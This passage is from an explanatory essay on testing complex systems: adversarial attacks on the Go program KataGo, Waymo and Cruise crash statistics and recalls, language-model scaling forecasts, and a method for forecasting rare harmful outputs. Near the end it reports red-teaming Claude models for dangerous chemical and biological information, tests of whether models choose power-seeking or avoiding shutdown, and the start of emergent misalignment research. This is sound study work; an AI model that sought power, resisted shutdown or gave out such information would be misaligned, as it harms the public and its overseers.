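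Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the first, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, a different kind of image-processing network. KataGo's developer had suggested that working from small patches might be why KataGo misjudged large groups.

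| Defence | New attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
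| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploited a different weakness. KataGo gave away two stones in positions where it could normally capture one back, but the "superko" rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position, made the recapture illegal. According to KataGo's developer, this rule almost never matters, and the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the rule changes. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search fixes it more easily than it fixes the mistakes involving rings.

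The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Each defender also learned to win nearly every game against the particular attack it had trained on. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might solve the problem, but in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. A human teacher, by contrast, can easily explain to a novice how to deal with the rings.

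Nobody seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 that settles whether the weakness is gone. KataGo's developers added experimental support for training transformers in May 2026, according to KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026). *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo's new transformer networks misread fewer complicated fights. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they can beat an attacker trained against them, and the earlier transformer lost to one. Shin's victories don't do much to settle the question either, because he won the deciding game by playing quietly for territory.

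### Adversarial search as a form of testing

Adversarial search means looking for failures deliberately instead of sampling cases and counting how many go wrong. If KataGo won every game in a sample of 1,000 independent games against ordinary opponents, the rule of three would put its failure rate against such opponents below about 0.3%. Yet the attacker beat the same program 97% of the time. The opponent is part of KataGo's environment, so a new opponent can completely change the results even when KataGo stays the same.

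A single reproducible loss proves that a program has a weakness, but a search that finds none proves much less, because the searcher may just have been bad at searching. In the nine-round experiment, three of the intermediate versions of KataGo looked fairly robust until the final attacker beat them too. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compares several methods for getting a program that predicts board game moves to produce an illegal move. The best method usually beat the others by a wide margin, while another did about as well as playing random moves. A tester who had only the weaker method would have rated the program far too highly.

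Strong searches can also take a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts the KataGo attack with MADRID, which doesn't need to train an attacker before looking for situations that a program handles badly. Faster methods would let testers try many more attacks, but none of these searches can check Go as completely as Bak and Tran checked the rounded version of ACAS Xu, where they could work backwards from every possible collision.

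### Whether the failure needed an adversary

These results support the view that a small action space and a single goal don't make a system predictable once it has too many possible states to check. But the number of states is only part of the explanation. KataGo plays superbly in most positions it meets, including ones it has never seen, but fails in a kind of position that rarely came up in its training. The vision transformer misjudged rings even on an 11 by 11 board. The size of the state space matters because developers have to rely on the system to generalise, and they can't check every state to find where it fails to.

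An adversary had to search for this failure, so it is probably weak evidence about ordinary use. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. Most of the simple attacks they wrote by hand did badly. The rings hardly matter to someone who only wants a program to review their games.

Ordinary analysis does find mistakes, but usually less dramatic ones. The notes to KataGo's opening book for a 7-by-7 board describe errors in its live judgement that were caught and corrected by systematically expanding the book. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that longer analysis left most of the supposedly drawn openings unchanged but greatly changed its assessment of some other variations. These were misjudged positions rather than lost games, and finding them did not require attacking the program.

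The sceptic's argument is weaker once an attack becomes public. People copied the ring strategy without any special access to the programs they were playing, and online players found new kinds of ring, which KataGo's developers then added to its training. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. KataGo's years of apparently safe use were decent evidence of how it would do against opponents trying to play good Go, but not of how it would do against someone who knew the published attack.

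## Road vehicles on open roads

Hardly anyone on an ordinary street is trying to make a self-driving car fail, so the car rarely meets the kind of opponent that beat KataGo. The problem is that nobody can list all the situations it will meet. The designers of ACAS Xu could describe an encounter between two aircraft with seven numbers, and Go has a finite, though extremely large, set of positions. No comparable description covers everything that can happen on a street. Since autumn 2025, robotaxis in American cities have encountered dead traffic lights, flooded roads and school buses with their stop arms out, and they have handled some cases of each badly.

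Better sensors wouldn't remove this difficulty. *TeraSim* (2025) presents a simulator with realistic traffic and uses it to test the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The planner was given the true position of every nearby object and the state of every traffic light. In about 6,000 runs, it still crashed about four times per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. This result is weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, which run different software. But this planner had only a car's few controls to operate, and it couldn't cope with other road users even with accurate information about its surroundings.

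The car also has to balance the goals of safety, progress, comfort and obeying the law, which often conflict. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi near a school in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, leaving her with minor injuries. In *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Blad (2026) reports Waymo's defence that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo estimates from its model that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph.

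That comparison takes the 17 mph as given. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, is looking into how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at drop-off time. A slower car might have stopped in time, but somebody has to decide how slowly a car should pass every school, because no test can determine the right speed.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe

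The obvious way to test a car's safety is to drive it a long way and count the people it hurts. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far the car would have to go. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, which gives 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

With miles as the trials, the rule of three gives the distance n that a car would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than r per mile:

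n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one person died along the way, that distance would rise to about 435 million miles by the same reasoning.

Even then, the test would only show that the car was no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is better takes far more driving. Let λ₀ be the human death rate and λ₁ the car's true rate. Kalra and Paddock use

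n = λ₁ · [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

where 1.645 sets the confidence at 95% and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so small improvements are very expensive to prove. A car that is 20% safer than human drivers needs 11 billion miles, and one that is 5% safer needs 215 billion.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
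|---|---|---|---|
| No events, so the rate is at most the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Large improvements are much cheaper to prove. If a car's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, about 580 million miles would probably be enough. At that distance, a tester could claim an improvement after as many as two deaths, and there would be an 87% chance of having no more than two. (The formula above isn't reliable for such small counts, so this comes from the exact Poisson distribution, treating each death as a separate event.)

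Another way to reduce the test mileage needed is to count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016) proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, reasoning that seat belts and airbags will go on preventing deaths whoever is driving. About a million miles would be enough. This approach works if a driverless car's crashes are about as likely to kill someone as a human driver's.

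All these calculations also assume that r stays the same for the whole distance. A software update can change r, and developers update their software so often that no single version accumulates many miles. They can pool the miles of every version, but the result is a precise average across versions, most of which are no longer in use. Waymo pools them, arguing that splitting the data weakens the statistics and that studies of automatic emergency braking also combine different versions and manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for finding out whether the fleet has reduced injuries, but it can't show that the latest update is safe. Waymo relies on checks before each release for that.

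### What Waymo's cars have done so far

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts its crashes from the reports that all operators of driverless cars must send to NHTSA. It compares them with police records of crashes in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Both counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

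| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Anyone reported an injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |

Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 707 more injury crashes than its vehicles over the same distance, which puts its own total at about 156. The true reduction is then between 79% and 85%, by the Poisson method Waymo uses for its crash rates. The range for serious injuries is wider, from about 83% to 99%, because Waymo had only about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. These ranges exclude uncertainty in the human benchmark.

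Waymo hasn't yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, so it doesn't report them separately from other serious crashes. Even with no deaths, its 220.6 million miles would fall short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. But its mileage is growing quickly. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, before Waymo included Atlanta. The other four areas therefore added about 45 million miles in three months. At that pace, the fleet would reach 580 million about two years later.

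Waymo publishes these updates itself, but they follow methods from peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 7.1 million miles. In 2025, they divided the crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

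The data to March 2026 show the same pattern. Waymo had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 340, and 6 with pedestrians instead of 81. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear collisions, with 73 instead of 139. Presumably this is because a car can do more about what is in front of it than about an inattentive driver behind it.

### Choosing which humans to compare with

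The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving cars without the latest safety equipment. Someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi might prefer a comparison with a sober driver in a new car. Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober people drive.

Insurance claims offer a partial check. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* also summarises, compared claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so better equipment explains little of the difference. The comparison doesn't resolve the point about drunk drivers, because some people with new cars also drive drunk.

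The choice of benchmark can change the percentages a lot. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco but only 62% below it in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates were fairly close, at 0.70 and 0.91 crashes per million miles. Most of the gap between the percentages comes from the human benchmarks, which were 7.25 and 2.42.

Waymo also adjusts the injury benchmark upwards, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. If Waymo does this by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, the unadjusted benchmark would be about 2.66 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would be 73% below it instead of 82%. Waymo concedes that the benchmark isn't matched for time of day, and that its cars sometimes drive empty, so there are fewer people inside to hurt. But airbags still go off in empty cars, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes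 did.

None of these objections seems big enough to cancel an 82% reduction, but they are reasons not to treat the number as exact. The number also applies only where the cars drive, and analysts complain that they drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026).

### How engineers make the problem smaller

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, such as a particular city, certain types of road, a range of speeds and no snow. Engineers can't list everything that might happen on a street, so they deliberately limit where and when the car operates. This makes the car's environment smaller but doesn't change its action space, because the car still steers and brakes as before.

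Waymo has used the same method to deal with faults it couldn't repair at once. In 2026, it recalled the software of 3,791 vehicles because a car might slow down at a flooded road and then drive into the water. According to NHTSA, Waymo had not finished a repair, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Waymo issued another recall that year because its cars might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. It restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software, according to NHTSA.

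Weather limits help only if the car or its operator can tell when the car is about to cross them. A city can be inside the car's operating domain at noon and flooded by one o'clock.

Engineers test scenarios within the domain, such as another car cutting in front. They might describe this scenario by the two cars' speeds, the gap between them, how quickly the other car moves across and how hard it then brakes. Ten values for each of these five variables give 100,000 versions, which a simulator can run through easily. Neighbouring values usually produce similar behaviour, so the equivalence classes and pairwise tests that NIST recommends for ordinary software are useful here too.

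Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are good evidence about whether the software avoids crashes that result from human mistakes, but they can't reveal mistakes that only a computer would make, because the crash records include only human driving.

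Scenario tests also don't produce a crash rate unless somebody knows how often each scenario occurs, and they cover only what engineers have thought of. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, addresses the second limitation. It deals with hazards that arise even though every part of the vehicle works as designed, such as a camera system that classifies a picture of a cyclist as a real one. The standard divides scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. When engineers know that a scenario is hazardous, they can redesign the car or keep it out of that situation. They have to search for unknown hazards with simulations, road tests and reports from cars in service. They can never prove that they have found every hazard, so the standard requires them to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

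Another advantage of road safety is that regulators, insurers and developers broadly agree on what counts as harm. Police were recording crashes and injuries long before robotaxis existed, so Waymo had records to compare its cars with.

### When stopping is the wrong thing to do

Unlike aircraft, cars can slow down and stop as a fallback. If a car's software can't identify what is in front of it, the car can often avoid harm by standing still until the problem goes away or someone helps. A good fallback greatly reduces what engineers have to predict, since the software only needs to detect that a situation is unfamiliar, without interpreting it.

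Stopping a car can be dangerous on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a freeway, and it obstructs traffic almost anywhere. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic in December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights in San Francisco. Because the cars in a fleet can stall together, they can obstruct a whole district rather than a single junction.

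Pulling over is often better than stopping in place, but it requires the car's software to identify correctly what has just happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull out of traffic, as it was programmed to do after a side impact. As it pulled over, it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

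Cruise recalled the software of 950 cars and acknowledged in its recall report to NHTSA that the cars might pull over after a crash when it would be better to stay put. This counts against Bishop's suggestion to count crashes instead of deaths. His argument assumes that crashes are fatal about as often with driverless cars as with human drivers, but very few human drivers would have moved the car with a person under it.

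Cruise also estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A tester would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such collision.

The Cruise car did its most avoidable harm after it had already reached its fallback. Similarly, the software Waymo recalled over flooded roads sensibly slowed the car but then kept driving. Waymo's cars also slowed for school buses and then drove on.

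### The school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving round one. NHTSA opened an inquiry the next month, and the Austin school district then reported 19 more cases, including one in which a pupil was still in the road (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025).

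Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The fault developed like this:

1. Waymo had given its cars a feature that stops them getting in the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses.
2. On 20 August 2025, it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do.
3. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus.
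4. It then moved off to clear the way, while the lights were still flashing.

Nothing had broken, and it is sensible for a car both to stop for school buses and to avoid blocking them. The problem came from how the software ranked these two aims, and Waymo changed the ranking so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard. It arose from the car's goals rather than its actions, which were only to stop and then go.

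It also shows how an update can undermine old evidence. The feature had been in the cars for some time, and NHTSA notes that Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July 2025. According to Waymo, the behaviour appeared only with the August release, so those miles couldn't have revealed it. The release was in wide use for about two months and covered perhaps 17 million miles, at the 2 million miles a week that NHTSA mentions. If nobody had died in that time, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, which is roughly 16 times the average for human drivers.

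Crash statistics would not have shown that Waymo's cars were driving past children getting off buses. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with this fault and no collisions, so its crash record could have kept improving while the fault remained.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't impose rules, gives a preliminary account of one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote employee, who wrongly replied that the bus's signals weren't active. The car then drove past the bus, as did five human drivers.

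This would have looked like the same fault to a parent at the bus stop, but it had a different cause, and repairing the software's priorities wouldn't have prevented it. Testers who put every case of passing a school bus into one equivalence class could have tested the repaired version, seen it wait and concluded that they had fixed the problem.

NHTSA has since opened a second inquiry, into whether the repair worked. The agency says most of the violations came after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has greatly improved the cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March 2026.

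Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when pupils were catching buses, but Waymo refused. The change would have narrowed the operational design domain by a few hours a day. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has asked what rule a company should use to decide when to stop operating after someone has documented that its cars are breaking the law. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Waymo's defence, according to Lung and Carlson, is that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. That may be true, and the five drivers in Austin reflect badly on human drivers, but it doesn't explain why Waymo couldn't keep its cars off the road during those hours until it had fixed them.

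### Surprises that happen only once

Developers often improve a self-driving car by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the cause and repeating the process. Koopman's best-known argument, made in 2018, is that this may stop working long before the car is safe if most of the remaining danger comes from a vast number of different surprises, each extremely rare.

Suppose that in each of two cities, a car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles. The first city has only ten kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 10 million miles. After 100 million miles, the developer has met each kind about ten times and has almost certainly fixed them all. The second city has 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. Over the same distance, the developer meets about 100 surprises, nearly all of them different, and fixing every one removes about 0.1% of the danger. Both cities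 start with the same crash rate, so the developer can tell them apart only by whether the surprises start to repeat.

Waymo replies that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so difficult situations that are rare for any one driver, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or another driver running a red light, are routine for the fleet. It also cites its cars' much lower crash rate than human drivers' as evidence that they can handle such situations.

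This is a good answer about injuries. A crash rate measured over 220.6 million miles includes rare surprises as well as common ones, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Waymo's cars may never have met most kinds of surprise, but they have met many surprises and mostly got through them without hurting anyone. They must generalise fairly well, since nobody could have prepared them for all of those situations.

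Koopman's argument is stronger for events that are both rare and severe, because a fleet can have an excellent injury rate for years before the first such event. It is stronger still when one cause affects many cars at once. In the statistics, each mile is an independent trial, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so the cars tend to respond alike where human drivers would make different decisions. The power failure in San Francisco, for example, stopped many of them on the same day.

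### Approving a car before it has driven the miles

American regulators mostly deal with these uncertainties after vehicles go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and do not need federal approval before selling them, but NHTSA can investigate and order recalls. Some states also require permits, and California suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks after the dragging crash.

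The European Union uses type approval, in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Under the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, a manufacturer must define the operational design domain and show how it manages safety. The authority audits this and tests the vehicle in chosen scenarios, on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer must also report safety problems once the vehicle is in use. A United Nations forum has drafted global rules with much the same requirements.

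The EU regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 mph, that is 750 million miles, more than three times as far as Waymo's whole fleet had driven by March 2026. No manufacturer could drive that far before approval, so the authority has to base its decision mainly on the audit, the scenarios and the manufacturer's own argument that the car is safe.

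## Language models that only write text

A language model has no single purpose, whereas a regulator who approves a driverless car knows what the car is for. Users ask the model for wedding speeches, tax advice, Latin homework and help with a rash, and it responds to every request by writing text. Unless a developer gives the model tools, its text can affect the world only through the people who read it.

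A language model writes by picking tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁷⁰ possible passages of 33 tokens (a fairly long sentence), roughly three times the number of legal positions in Go. Forecasting exactly what a model will write is not feasible, and often there is no reason to try, since many people use these models to get text they couldn't have predicted. Researchers have had more success forecasting how well a model will do and how often it will misbehave.

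### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss would be 0.69 if p were always one half, and 1.39 if p were always one quarter.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes the regular fall in loss when developers increase a model's size, training data and computing power together. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the loss follows an almost straight line over several orders of magnitude, so a developer can estimate a model's loss before training it. Models with lower loss also tend to perform better on many tasks, on average.

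Individual abilities were much less regular. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, came in several sizes, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80% right. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season. The loss is an average over all the training text, and arithmetic is a tiny part of that text.

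*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and it lists dozens of examples. One is deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance at this, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about three times as many parameters, so even developers who had studied the failure closely had misjudged what more scale would do.

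### Whether the jumps are real

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task needs L correct tokens in a row and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is then pᴸ, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, even if p rises steadily.

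Their argument can be tried on the GPT-3 additions, by treating each answer as three digits and taking the cube root of the score:

| Parameters | Whole sum correct | Each digit correct, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion | Under 1% | Under 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The last column rises much less abruptly than the one before it. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a proper version of this test on GPT-3 models with two other kinds of sum. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but generated many more test questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. They also looked at claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% of them appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

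Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved with model size while the ordinary scores were still flat. But they couldn't use this to predict the size at which the scores would start to rise sharply, and they thought the scoring method was at best an incomplete explanation for the rise.

A smoother measure helps a forecaster only if someone tracks it. Even then, small errors in p, the chance of getting each token right, become large errors in the predicted success rate. If a task needs 50 correct tokens, a model with p = 0.90 succeeds 0.5% of the time and one with p = 0.95 succeeds 7.7% of the time. The all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about, because a program with one wrong line may not run.

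Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both views. They trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. The training sums had up to 35 digits, and the test sums had 40. At many sizes, some runs learned to handle the longer sums while others failed almost completely, with few in between. The proportion of runs that succeeded rose fairly gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the random seeds.

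Zhao and colleagues still found the two clusters when they measured loss instead of correct answers, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain them. They found something similar in a real language model with half a billion parameters, after randomly resetting part of its last layer and retraining it 80 times. A model three times as large avoided the near-zero failures with the same training data. This suggests that luck matters less for abilities well within a model's capacity, but nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times to check, and a company that trains one flagship model sees only one of the possible outcomes.

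### Forecasting test scores since 2025

Researchers still disagree about how often scores follow a simple trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fell, varied irregularly or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up also changed the trend. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a smooth curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

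Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They predict a score Q directly from the training computation C with

−ln Q = A / C^α

where A and α are constants for each test. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies −ln Q by the same factor. If a model scores 40% and one with ten times the computation scores 60%, −ln Q has fallen from 0.916 to 0.511. Another tenfold increase should bring it to 0.285, which is a score of about 75%. (For multiple-choice tests, they first adjust the scores for guessing.)

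Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to their smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much training computation. Across 12 tests, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on the worst, a set of school mathematics problems. These are good forecasts, but the researchers trained all the models with the same recipe and fitted the curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. The formula can forecast how fast an ability will grow once it is visible, but not when it will first appear. Many of the disputed cases involved abilities on which models still scored near chance.

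Companies also change their training methods between models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the score a model could reach with a given amount of computation, whatever the method. They fitted a curve that 98% of existing models fell below, then checked it against models released in the following months. On four of six tests, between 0% and 4% of the newer models beat the curve, close to the 2% expected if it were exactly right. On hard mathematics problems, the newer models kept exceeding the curve, presumably because developers had learned to get better mathematical performance from the same amount of computation.

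*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly summarises the research as showing that better scoring removes only some of the irregularity, and that loss is a reliable guide to ability as long as the training data stay the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale and extends the trend to October 2028, projecting about twice as much improvement over three years as there was between GPT-4o and GPT-5. It also cautions that the trend may already have changed. Someone planning for 2028 could use that figure as a rough guide to overall progress, but not to predict which tasks models will get better at. Wei and colleagues pointed out that nobody is likely to know the full range of tasks a language model can do, so it isn't possible to plot a curve for every task.

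### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

All these forecasts concern what a model can do at its best, whereas a developer about to release one also wants to know how it will behave at its worst. A safety test might contain a thousand queries, and a popular model receives billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to bridge the gap with information that a pass-or-fail test throws away. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the thousandth, so each query has its own probability of producing the bad behaviour. They call this the elicitation probability, and their method goes like this:

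1. Choose a behaviour and a test that gives a yes or no for any output, such as whether it contains usable instructions for making a particular poison.
2. Draw a sample of queries of the kind that users will send.
3. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query. The direct way is to generate hundreds of answers and count the bad ones. If the behaviour is a single specific sentence, the model's own token probabilities give p in one step.
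4. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
5. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share S of sampled queries that score at least as high, and fit the straight line ln S = aψ + b.
6. Extend the line to S = 1/n and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that insurers use to estimate flood risk. For a wide class of distributions, once ψ is high enough, ln S falls roughly in a straight line as ψ increases, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

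Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The worst has an elicitation probability of 10⁻³, and the tenth worst has one of 10⁻⁴. The top 1% of queries therefore begins at 10⁻⁴ and the top 0.1% at 10⁻³. On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, which here is three-quarters:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
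|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% |

This example uses two points to keep the arithmetic short, but the real method fits ten. If the developer had taken one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, they would most likely have seen no failures. The extrapolation indicates that a million queries will probably include one that produces the behaviour about one time in twenty.

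A model can also be risky overall even if each query carries little risk. If 100,000 people each send a query with a one in 100,000 chance of a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one of them gets a dangerous answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models from Anthropic, using requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off.

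The errors tended to fall on the safer side, since a developer here would rather have a false alarm than false reassurance. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Jones and colleagues also tried the method on behaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to set up a model as, for example, a medical or sales assistant. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved gaining power or avoiding being switched off. The forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what it would do in a real situation.

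The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. A developer can get close to this by sampling past conversations or running a small public trial, but users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do, and attackers look for whatever works, as they did with KataGo. Practical use also requires a longer extrapolation, since the experiments covered at most three orders of magnitude and going from a thousand queries to a billion covers six.

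Somebody has to choose a behaviour before the method can forecast it, and this limitation matters more for a system with so many uses. For a car, the list of things to count is short and mostly agreed. A developer can forecast whether a model will give out poison recipes or seek power because people already worry about those behaviours, but the method gives no warning of a harm that isn't on the list.

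### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered a failure that few people would have put on such a list. They took a finished language model and trained it further on a small set of examples of computer code with security holes, a process called fine-tuning. Afterwards, the model behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

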